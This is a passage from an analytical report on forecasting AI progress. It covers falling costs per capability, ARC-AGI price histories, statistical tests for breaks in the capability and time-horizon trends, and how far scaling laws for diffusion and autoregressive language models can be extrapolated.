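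The difference between 10,000 and 66 matters for the choice in the previous section. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run costs $1 million and an answer costs one cent. A hundredfold increase in inference adds 99 cents to each answer. Using 10,000 times more training instead pays for itself after about 10 billion answers, and using 66 times more does so after about 66 million. Both answer counts are too low if Ord is right that extra training also makes answers longer.

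Epoch AI's main reply to Ord's claim of a lasting burden is that the cost of any given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Ord's analysis of METR's tasks could not detect such a fall because it included only models that were the best available when they came out. Epoch AI's example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27%, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold over the eight months, or about fivefold a year.

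Epoch AI concedes that the fall may slow, since a model probably cannot shrink indefinitely and remain a capable agent. Small models that learn from the answers of larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, which would exaggerate the trend.

Data published since the exchange mostly support Epoch AI on the cost of a fixed capability. Emberson and Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall includes the tokens that reasoning models use, and it is faster than the range Epoch AI gave in February. But Ord's concern still applies to customers who move to each new model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.58 per task on its set of benchmarks, about 40% more than its predecessor. The price per token is the same, but the new model writes 30% more tokens and takes more turns on agent tasks. By contrast,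 OpenAI says in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that its model gets better results than earlier models with fewer tokens, although this is the seller's own account.

None of these figures tests Ord's 10,000-fold estimate. Testing it would require a series of models that differ only in how much reinforcement learning they received, with the compute stated for each.

### One set of puzzles from first success to cheap success

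Results on ARC-AGI-1 show how quickly an expensive answer became cheap. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. They may submit two answers. The nonprofit ARC Prize scores commercial models on 100 "semi-private" puzzles that it does not publish. In December 2024 it tested o3-preview, an early version of o3, on them. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% when it worked through each puzzle six times and 87.5% when it did so 1,024 times.

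Both tests used about 56,000 tokens per try. The second test used 170 times as many tokens in total because it made more tries, and it scored 12 percentage points higher.

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost by multiplying the tokens it used by the price of a similar model. The estimates for the same computation rose tenfold and then fell most of the way back as ARC Prize changed which model's price it used. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quotes the original figure of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, which matches o1's price of $60 per million tokens. At that price the cheaper semi-private test cost $20 per puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of the more expensive o1-pro, and Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives the new estimate as around $200.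 BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate for the larger test rose from about $3,000 per puzzle to about $30,000. Since December 2025 ARC Prize has used o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives $27 per puzzle for the cheaper test and $4,560 for the larger one.

The later costs are for models on sale or in preview:

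| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 tries | 75.7% | $27 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 tries | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The November figures come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post that calls the Deep Think cost a presumption. The last row is from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

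The scores in the first and last rows appear to come from the same test. ARC Prize verified both, and according to Chollet and colleagues, it reports leading results only on puzzles it keeps unpublished. But the settings differ, because OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles and combined several tries, while Gemini 3.1 Pro is a general commercial model. Gemini was also more likely to have seen the test, because ARC Prize exposes the semi-private puzzles to a company's servers whenever it tests a model. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge this risk and warn that reasoning models have brought new forms of contamination.

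The cost per puzzle fell 8,800-fold in fourteen months, from $4,560 to $0.52. On a log scale, more than half of that fall reflects the 170-fold cost of repeating each puzzle a thousand times for a slightly higher score. Measured from $27, which excludes that increase, the fall is about 52-fold, or 39-fold with ARC Prize's first price estimate and almost 400-fold with its second. For a forecaster who wants to know how quickly reasoning became cheaper, the 52-fold figure is the better measure, with that range around it.

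Customers could not have bought the December 2024 result at any of these prices. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less compute available for each question. In ARC Prize's tests, it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, and most high-effort runs returned no answer. The cost record therefore begins with a demonstration that no product matched for months.

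### Whether this is a new experience curve

The record looks like a new curve that starts high and falls quickly. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, while o3-preview cost more than five times as much. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro cost a tenth of what people had been paid. The pattern was similar on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having it revise its answers repeatedly, which increased the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% for $0.96 per puzzle, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

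Costs started high again on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games released in 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 for the whole test.

A high starting cost followed by a rapid fall is not specific to reasoning, though. The cost of scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 80-fold a year between o3-preview and Gemini 3 Pro, close to Emberson and Roodman's 75-fold rate for newly reached scores. At their rate, o3-preview's $27 would fall to $0.51 after eleven months, and Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.49. This is not a fair test of their rate, because they estimated it in 2026 from data that include the same period. But it suggests that reasoning models became cheaper at about the usual pace for a new capability, which gives little evidence that the shift to reasoning changed the slope.

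The starting cost is also less clear than it appears in the table. ARC Prize notes that a large ensemble of low-compute programs from its 2024 competition could already score 81% on a separate private set of puzzles. Those programs were specialised for ARC, and the sets may differ in difficulty, but they probably solved such puzzles for much less than $27. If so, o3-preview might stand out only on a graph restricted to general-purpose models, and not appear on one showing the lowest cost of any method.

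Even that graph can leave out expensive early results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. A leaderboard with that rule would include o3-preview's 75.7% result but not the 87.5% result from its larger test, which cost $456,000.

Little in the earlier data indicated how large the change would be. ARC Prize notes that OpenAI's general models took four years to go from 0% on ARC-AGI-1 with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. A straight line through those scores would have reached 75% around 2080. Cost data were no more useful, because no general-purpose model had scored near 75% before o3-preview, so that capability had no earlier price to extrapolate from.

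## Testing whether a trend has already broken

A forecaster who cannot predict a reset may still be able to detect one soon after it starts by testing whether a single straight line still fits the data. For AI, analysts have mostly run this test on capability scores because price series at a fixed capability are short. The results are good evidence that the best models began to improve faster in 2024, but weaker evidence about the cause. They don't measure cost.

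### Comparing a straight line with a bent one

The test needs a scale on which steady progress looks like a straight line. A quantity that doubles every year curves upwards on ordinary axes, so a bent line will fit it better than a straight one even though its growth rate never changes. Prices and task lengths therefore belong on a logarithmic scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, already behaves much like a logarithm. It updates the combined score from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and that score rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute.

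The analyst then goes through the models in order of release and keeps each one that beat every earlier score. When Epoch AI did this for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 records remained. The next step is to fit two equations to the records:

y = a + b · t

y = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score, t is the date, τ is the date of the break and c is the change in slope. The second equation describes a line that bends at τ but doesn't jump. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of τ, leaving out the edges of the period, and kept the one that gave the smallest squared errors. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

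A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the straight line is the special case in which c is zero. The analyst therefore needs a penalty for the extra parameters. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. With 17 records, each parameter adds 2.8 to the BIC, so the two extra ones (the break date and the second slope) add 5.7. The bend cut the squared errors by about two fifths, which lowered the first term by about 9. The BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0, and Epoch AI puts the odds in favour of the bent line at 5.7 to 1, if both lines were equally likely beforehand.

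Those odds probably favour a break too strongly. The formula counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, although the analyst tried thousands of dates and kept the one that fit best. Neighbouring dates give nearly the same fit, so the search is like running several separate tests rather than thousands. With five independent tests and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Counting the search as one extra parameter would shrink the bent line's lead from 3.4 to 0.6, and counting it as two would put the straight line ahead.

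A better correction is to simulate the whole procedure. The analyst generates many artificial series with a single slope, the same number of records and realistic noise, searches each one for a break, and counts how often adding a break improves the fit as much as it does in the real data. Epoch AI ran a different check. It resampled its own records 2,000 times and found that the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but it doesn't show how often the same search would find a bend in a straight trend.

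### How record series and new benchmarks create false breaks

A record is the highest of several noisy scores, so it rises with the number of attempts. Suppose capability doesn't change and each model's score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If developers release one frontier model in a period, its score will on average be accurate. If they release five, the best score will on average be 1.7 points too high. Going from one release to five would therefore look like more than two months of progress at 8 points a year.

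More frequent releases also raise a daily series of the best available score. The series stays flat between releases while developers keep improving unreleased models. If those models improve by 8 points a year, the series lags behind them by an average of 2 points when records come every six months and 0.7 points when they come every two months. Moving from six-month to two-month gaps therefore adds 1.3 points, which an analyst may mistake for faster progress.

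Benchmarks cause a different problem. Each one stops measuring progress once models answer nearly everything correctly, so a long series has to join several of them. The early part of the joined series rests on little evidence. Epoch AI accepted models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores, and the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. An error of a few points in an early model's score changes the slope of the old trend and therefore the apparent size of the break. In Ho and colleagues' data, the acceleration is 1.95-fold when only models from 2023 onwards are used and about 1.7-fold when earlier models are included.

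Developers may also train their models for the benchmarks that the index includes. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results developers publish with benchmarks that developers ignore. Models scored higher on the published benchmarks by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences that large. Training for benchmarks is therefore unlikely to explain a near-doubling of the slope, though it could explain a small part of it.

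### Evidence from four measures

Progress may also have sped up gradually, a possibility left out when comparing only a straight line with a bent one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the length of software tasks that models can complete, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves include a single line, a line with a break, several kinds of smooth acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

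Epoch AI built each series in four ways to reduce the effects of release frequency: using only the records; using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; using the best score available on each day; and using a daily series that rises evenly from one record to the next. Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted the six months after the data it was fitted to, starting with the early data and adding one observation at a time.

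Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, however Epoch AI built the series. Two separate lines did best overall, with a one-time jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it sped up abruptly.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about applying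 the faster trend to work such as legal drafting.

The separate lines' success in this contest doesn't mean that anyone could have used them to predict the acceleration. The first ECI forecasts start from June 2024, when OpenAI had not yet released a reasoning model and there was no second group of models to fit a line to.

### Task lengths and the limit of measurement

The task-length measure comes from METR. It records how long skilled people take over each of its software tasks and then fits a curve for each model,

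log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The model's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for the horizons of the best models with three different starting dates:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
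| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

These rates all come from one series, and every row includes the most recent models. Anyone who picks 2024 as the starting date after looking at the graph has also searched for a break without correcting for the search. But the choice matters, because after two years a forecast at the fastest rate is about 22 times as high as one at the slowest.

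Each model's horizon is also very uncertain. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two lucky successes could raise a model's horizon a lot. In the data Epoch AI used, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. At a doubling time of 89 days, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about ten months.

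The horizon scale is also uneven in one range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A steadily improving model should therefore cross that range quickly and then appear to slow down. This could create a false break, but it probably doesn't explain the acceleration in METR's graph, because METR assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that the resulting horizons almost exactly match a rescaled score of each model's general ability on the tasks, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

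Since May 2026, METR's time-horizon series has been of little use for detecting new changes in the trend. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and considers estimates above that unreliable with its present tasks, the longest of which take about 30 hours. If the doubling time shortened again now, the graph would not show it. Longer tasks would not fully solve this, because METR's tasks are self-contained and METR (2026) notes that most projects that take people months require collaboration.

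### Whether reasoning models caused the break

The best break date for the ECI is 8 April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. The 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which also ends before the release. Taken literally, this rules out reasoning models as the cause of the acceleration. However, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, on METR's task lengths in October 2024, just after the release.

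The early date could result from the equation, which allows the trend to bend but not to jump. Epoch AI later drew separate lines through the records of reasoning models and other models, using data up to September 2026. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6. When o1-preview was released in September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. The bent-line equation requires the two lines to meet, and these would meet in early February 2024. A jump in September 2024 can therefore lead the test to report a bend seven months too early.

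But in the same records, progress in non-reasoning models also appears to have sped up. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points. In the following year it rose by 11.1 points, which is much closer to the reasoning trend than to the average of 6. The contrast depends partly on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. If the true score was about 121, near the bottom of its 90% interval, the first year's gain was almost 6 points, and the second year's was still roughly double that.

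The grouping of models is also imperfect, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the non-reasoning line ends there by definition. Over the same few months, developers also increased reinforcement learning, spending on inference and the use of long chains of reasoning, and Epoch AI does not claim to separate their effects. Most likely, reasoning models brought a large jump and sustained a faster pace, while some of the acceleration began earlier for other reasons. The record series has too few models from 2023 and 2024 to estimate how much.

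### A break or an approaching ceiling

A curve that has been rising faster may also be about to flatten. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to 15 of METR's record models. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off. The fitted curve had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

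That comparison uses minutes, not their logarithms, so errors on the newest models determine the result. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 162 minutes, adds about 262 to the sum of squared errors. A tenfold error on GPT-2, with a horizon of 0.04 minutes, adds about 0.1. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms, so equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them.

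Later results contradict the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid is steepest at half its final height, and this one was steepest around June 2025, when the best models had horizons of roughly 100 minutes. That implies a ceiling near 200 minutes, but Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 960 minutes. Ge and colleagues had said that they meant only to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

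Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two sigmoids, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning, with their steepest points in November 2024 and June 2026. On this view, the long exponential trend is made up of successive technologies that each level off, like the joined cost curves of successive manufacturing processes. The trend then continues only if another breakthrough arrives in time. This model's forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then falls below it. By then, METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models. The ECI showed no slowdown up to that point, since its record rose 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, or about 15 points a year.

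The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that straight, quadratic, power-law and saturating trends in the logarithm of the time horizon fitted METR's data equally well but led to different forecasts. The straight trend reaches a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, and the quadratic one between mid-2028 and early 2032. Fitting the same data more precisely won't settle which trend is right. METR also says there is little data on how much faster than exponentially horizons might grow.

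### How long detection takes

Even with a suitable measure, a change of slope takes time to distinguish from noise. Suppose the trend steepens from 8 to 15 points a year, records arrive every two months, and each has independent noise of 1.5 points. These figures are realistic for the ECI, whose 13 reasoning records came about 53 days apart and scattered around their trend by about 1.2 points. Suppose also that the forecaster knows the old trend and the exact date of the break, which nobody does in practice.

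After n new records, the standard error of the new slope is

SE = σ / (h · √(n(n² − 1)/12))

where σ is the noise and h is the time between records in years. With σ = 1.5, h = 1/6 and five records, this gives 2.8 points a year. The slope has risen by 7, which is 2.5 standard errors. With four records it is only 1.7, short of the usual threshold of two. Detection therefore takes about five records, or ten months.

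The formula allows for the new line to start above or below the old one. If the forecaster assumes that it starts exactly on the old line, detection is quicker:

| New records | Months | Change in standard errors, starting level unknown | Change in standard errors, starting on the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

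A forecaster using the quicker test can easily mistake a one-time step for a change of slope. If a new method raised scores by 4.7 points once and the slope stayed at 8 points a year, the test would indicate after three records that the slope had risen by about 12 points a year. A forecaster who relied on that result would expect the gain to repeat every year. The slower test is safer for a suspected reset.

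Ten months is also an average, and noise could hide the change for longer. The chance of passing the threshold by the fifth record is about two in three. If the slope rose by only half as much, detection would take seven records. Having to estimate the break date and the old slope adds more delay. In the real series, the fifth record after April 2024 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the end of March 2025, when reasoning models had been widely known for six months.

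Ho and colleagues report much faster detection. They simulated benchmark results in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, and their method usually noticed within two or three months. One reason is that their simulations had plenty of data, with 40 to 120 new models a year. Their example also had less noise, equal to about five weeks of progress rather than the ten weeks in the calculation above. When they raised the noise from half to four times their baseline, detection took about four times as long.

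Their rule is also less strict, because it reports an acceleration whenever the second slope exceeds the first by a chosen ratio, without testing whether chance could explain the difference. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. If 10 of 100 periods contain a real acceleration and the rule catches all of them, it will also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be real. Ho and colleagues recommend the rule only as a prompt for further investigation. With a twofold threshold, it would not have flagged the 2024 break, which they measured at 1.95-fold.

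### What a capability break shows about cost

The ECI does not include speed or price, as Ho and colleagues state. The same 7-point gain could therefore come from a cheaper training method, which lowers the cost of capability, or from making every answer thirty times as long, which makes each answer better but more expensive.

A faster capability trend can change what some buyers pay even if no cost curve has changed. Suppose a company always uses a model 10 points behind the best. Its level of capability was first reached 15 months ago if the best models improve by 8 points a year, compared with 8 months ago if they improve by 15. If the cost of a given level falls 13-fold each year after a model first reaches it, the company's level has become about 25 times cheaper in the first case but only 5 or 6 times cheaper in the second. So when the trend speeds up, the company pays a larger fraction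 of what its level of capability cost when first reached.

A test for a break in cost has to use cost data, such as the logarithm of the price per completed task at a fixed score. Few such series are long enough. Epoch AI fitted some of its 2025 price trends to only four prices, and a bent line has four parameters, so it could pass through all four points whether or not the trend had changed. The median decline was steeper from 2024 onwards, but the analysis excluded reasoning models, so this is not evidence that reasoning training started a new cost curve.

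## Looking for signs of a reset before it happens

Statistical tests can find a break only after several models have used the new method, so forecasters would like an earlier sign. If the new method already exists, even as a small experimental model that performs worse than the old one, they can measure how both methods improve with compute and extend the two lines to the point where they cross. Until it exists, all the data are about the old method and provide no direct evidence of what the new one would cost.

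### Before the new method exists

The usual warning sign is that the old curve flattens. In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), the McKinsey consultant Richard Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort spent on improving it. He argued that the result is an S-curve that levels off near a physical limit, and that a company should expect a rival technology when extra effort brings less and less improvement. His evidence is a set of case histories in which one technology replaced another, so it can't show how often a curve flattens and no replacement follows.

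Clayton Christensen tested the idea on computer disk drives in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). Individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different companies. Some firms got far more performance from a conventional component than rivals that had already judged it mature. Christensen suggests that this judgement may itself slow progress, because a company that expects a technology to reach its limit moves its engineers elsewhere. The study covers only one industry, but the same could easily happen in AI. If developers move researchers from pre-training to reinforcement learning, pre-training will improve more slowly whether or not it is near a limit.

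In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. Most improved in jumps separated by long flat periods, rather than along a single S-curve, so a flat period was a poor sign that a technology had finished improving. The performance curves of rival technologies crossed several times or not at all. The sample is small, comes mostly from electronics, and includes only technologies that reached the market.

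Patent data can also help predict how fast a technology will improve. *Estimating Technology Performance Improvement Rates by Mining Patent Data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) compared the measured improvement rates of 30 technologies with features of their patents. The best predictor was how central a technology's patents were in the patent citation network. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2021) then applied the method to 1,757 fields covering about 97% of US patents. The predicted rates range from 2% to 216% a year, with about 80% of the fields below 25%.

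These rates are averages for whole fields and already include any past resets. They may help a forecaster who has no cost data, but they don't show when the next jump will come. The 30 technologies also needed long performance records to be included, which favours established ones. A new AI method has few patents or none, and much of the research behind it appears in papers or stays secret.

Forecasters can also ignore the technology's details and count how often jumps happen. The research group AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020) and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate all at once. Five more brought between ten and a hundred years' worth, and another 48 departed from trends too unclear for a firm verdict. The group included trends in which somebody had suggested there was a jump,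 so the share of trends with one is probably higher in its sample than in technology generally.

The counts are also hard to apply to AI because AI Impacts measures a jump in years of earlier progress, and AI's earlier progress was very fast. The transformer's estimated 77-fold gain at 2017 levels of compute equals only about four years of progress at the 2.8-fold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues found. That would not count as even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, but it would have made a forecast of training costs badly wrong.

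### Extrapolating two methods to a crossing

Once a rival method exists, forecasters can begin to make calculations about it. Diffusion language models are a good current example. An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model writes one token after another. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills in several at a time, which can make it faster to run but makes it harder to train.

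Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models and fitted power laws to the best loss at five budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. For the autoregressive model and a diffusion model that works in blocks of four tokens, they got

L = 40.95 · C^(−0.0618)

L = 52.99 · C^(−0.0655)

At 10^20 FLOP, the diffusion model needs 4.1 times as much compute as the autoregressive one to reach the same loss. But its line is slightly steeper, so the two should meet eventually. Setting them equal gives

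C^0.0037 = 52.99 / 40.95 = 1.294

and so C is about 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Suppose that the largest training runs now use 10^27 FLOP and grow fivefold a year. They would reach the crossing in a little under five years.

Now suppose that the diffusion exponent is wrong by 0.001, or about 1.5% of its value, while the loss at 10^20 FLOP stays as measured:

| Diffusion exponent | Crossing (FLOP) | Years away |
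|---|---|---|
| 0.0665 | 10^28 | 1.5 |
| 0.0655 | 2 × 10^30 | 4.7 |
| 0.0645 | 10^34 | 10 |
| 0.0618 or less | never | |

The reason is clearer in a general formula. If the new method needs m times as much compute as the old one at a budget C₀, and the exponents are a for the old method and a′ for the new, the lines cross at

C = C₀ · m^(a/(a′ − a))

Here a/(a′ − a) is about 17, so the forecaster raises 4.1 to the 17th power, and a small change in a′ − a changes that power a lot. This way of forecasting works much better when the slopes differ clearly. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs and transformers, 0.067 and 0.093, the power is only 2.6. A method that started 4.1 times behind would catch up after about 38 times more compute, and an error of 0.001 in a′ − a would change that multiple only to 33 or 44.

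The result of an error test also depends on which part of the line is held fixed. The table keeps the loss at 10^20 FLOP at its measured value. Changing the exponent while keeping the coefficient (40.95 or 52.99) fixed would also change the losses in the measured range, which are not in doubt. When Gundlach and colleagues varied their exponent gap by 25% in this way, their estimate of total progress ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, a far wider range than when they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed.

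An even more basic problem is that the two laws above assume the floor under the loss is zero. Wang and colleagues also refitted their data with other floors and reported the exponents for a diffusion design with two parts, an encoder that reads the finished text and a decoder that fills in the next block. With a floor of zero, this design has a steeper curve than the autoregressive model, with an exponent of 0.063 against 0.062. The autoregressive model's curve is steeper if the floor is 1.5, at 0.147 against 0.131, and the diffusion model then falls further behind as compute grows.

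The higher floor fits the data better. It roughly halved the typical fitting error and nearly removed an error of about 1% that the zero-floor laws made at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, a budget outside the fitted range. Wang and colleagues keep the zero floor in their main results to allow comparison with earlier work, and they treat the exponents as valid only near the budgets they measured. The five-year forecast above therefore depends on a zero floor, even though their own data are evidence against it.

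A short extrapolation did much better. At 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the zero-floor laws predicted a loss gap of 0.257 between the autoregressive model and the encoder–decoder with 16-token blocks, and the measured gap was 0.262. So two scaling laws can be used to predict fairly well how a competing method will compare in a run three times larger than the last one, but they are much less reliable over ten orders of magnitude.

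### Why a small trial can hide a large gain

A forecaster might hope that an important new method would at least look impressive in its first tests. Gundlach and colleagues warn that it may not, if its advantage grows with compute. Their fitted laws for LSTMs and for a transformer with 2017-style components, after subtracting a floor of 1.9, are

L = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

L = 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

These lines cross at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, which a modern graphics card can perform in a second or less, so the transformer was ahead at any scale that mattered. But its gain grew from about sevenfold at 10^16 FLOP to fortyfold at 10^19. Someone who saw only a trial at the smaller scale and assumed the lines were parallel would have underestimated the gain at the larger scale by a factor of five or six.

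A sevenfold gain in a small trial is also easy to confuse with the effect of better tuning. Gundlach and colleagues compared two small LSTMs, one with and one without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training. The loss was 6.5 with the dropout settings recommended by a respected 2017 study, and 5.9 without dropout. By the fitted LSTM law, closing that gap with compute alone would take roughly eight times as much. One unsuitable setting could have hidden the transformer's whole advantage at that scale if it was in the transformer, or doubled the advantage on a log scale if it was in the LSTM.

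Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse in small trials and better in large ones. Researchers would probably drop most of these early, so nobody knows how many there are. Epoch AI adds that the difference in slope may depend on scale. A new method that gains on the old one between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP may stop gaining at 10^22.

### Three AI shifts tested backwards

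The best way to test these signs is to ask what a careful reader of public work could have known a year before each large shift in AI.

**The transformer** appeared in June 2017. It relates tokens to one another through a mechanism called attention, which translation systems had already used for almost two years by mid-2016, but only as an addition to recurrent networks like the LSTM. In June 2016, Google researchers published *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, which used attention without a recurrent network. Their model set a record on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with almost ten times fewer parameters than earlier systems. This hinted that attention might replace recurrence, but the test was one small task, and nobody had published scaling curves from which to estimate a gain.

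Even the first scaling curves would have misled people about the size of the reset. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a scaling study from late 2017 and another from 2022 found that exponents differed little between architectures. Evidence that transformers had a steeper slope came from speech modelling in 2021, four years after the architecture was introduced.

**Chinchilla scaling** was published in March 2022. A year earlier, the standard guide was the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Their rule increased training data so slowly that, at very large scale, it predicted a lower loss than their own formula allowed for that amount of data. They estimated that this contradiction would appear at very roughly 10^24 FLOP and concluded that their laws must fail before that point. GPT-3 had already used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A reader could have inferred that the rule would need revision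 within a few years and that data was the likely weak point.

The size of the saving was much harder to see. The formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives a gain of only 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times at 10^21. A team comparing the two rules at 10^20 FLOP would have found a saving of less than a fifth, which it could easily have attributed to noise. Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggested that the contradiction might mark the point where transformers had learned everything they could from text, so the warning was not a clear sign of a cheaper recipe.

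The public evidence beforehand was strongest for **reasoning models**, which arrived in September 2024. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that asking their PaLM model to write out its steps raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 18% to 57%. Sampling 40 answers and taking the most common one raised it to 74%. Andy Jones, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), found that in the game Hex, ten times more computation in training could replace about 15 times more during play, so it was already known that one could substitute for the other in at least one setting.

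By September 2023 a forecaster could reasonably have expected someone to train models to write out longer reasoning, and each answer to cost more. But the forecaster had no evidence of when this would happen, or that reinforcement learning would work so well on large language models.

| Shift | Arrival | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Weak hint | No | No |
| Chinchilla | A revision was due | Rough upper limit | No |
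| Reasoning models | Likely | No | Direction of the change in answer cost |

This test overstates how well a forecaster would have done, because we already know which hints to look for. Other methods looked promising in the same years and changed little. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced for image recognition in 2017, did very well on small tests with overlapping digits but never displaced the standard designs. A fair test would include every method with comparable early results, but nobody seems to have compiled a list of them. In all three cases, the useful evidence came from experiments with the new idea or from a flaw in the old theory, not from a change in a cost trend.

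### Diffusion language models

Several possible successors to today's methods now have published scaling data. Diffusion models have the most, and estimates of how far they trail autoregressive models have changed quickly. An influential 2025 study found that they needed 16 times as much training compute. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) reduced this to about 14 times for one family of diffusion models by using a simpler training objective. They found scaling slopes similar to that of autoregressive models for three families, but the other two needed 23 and 32 times as much compute.

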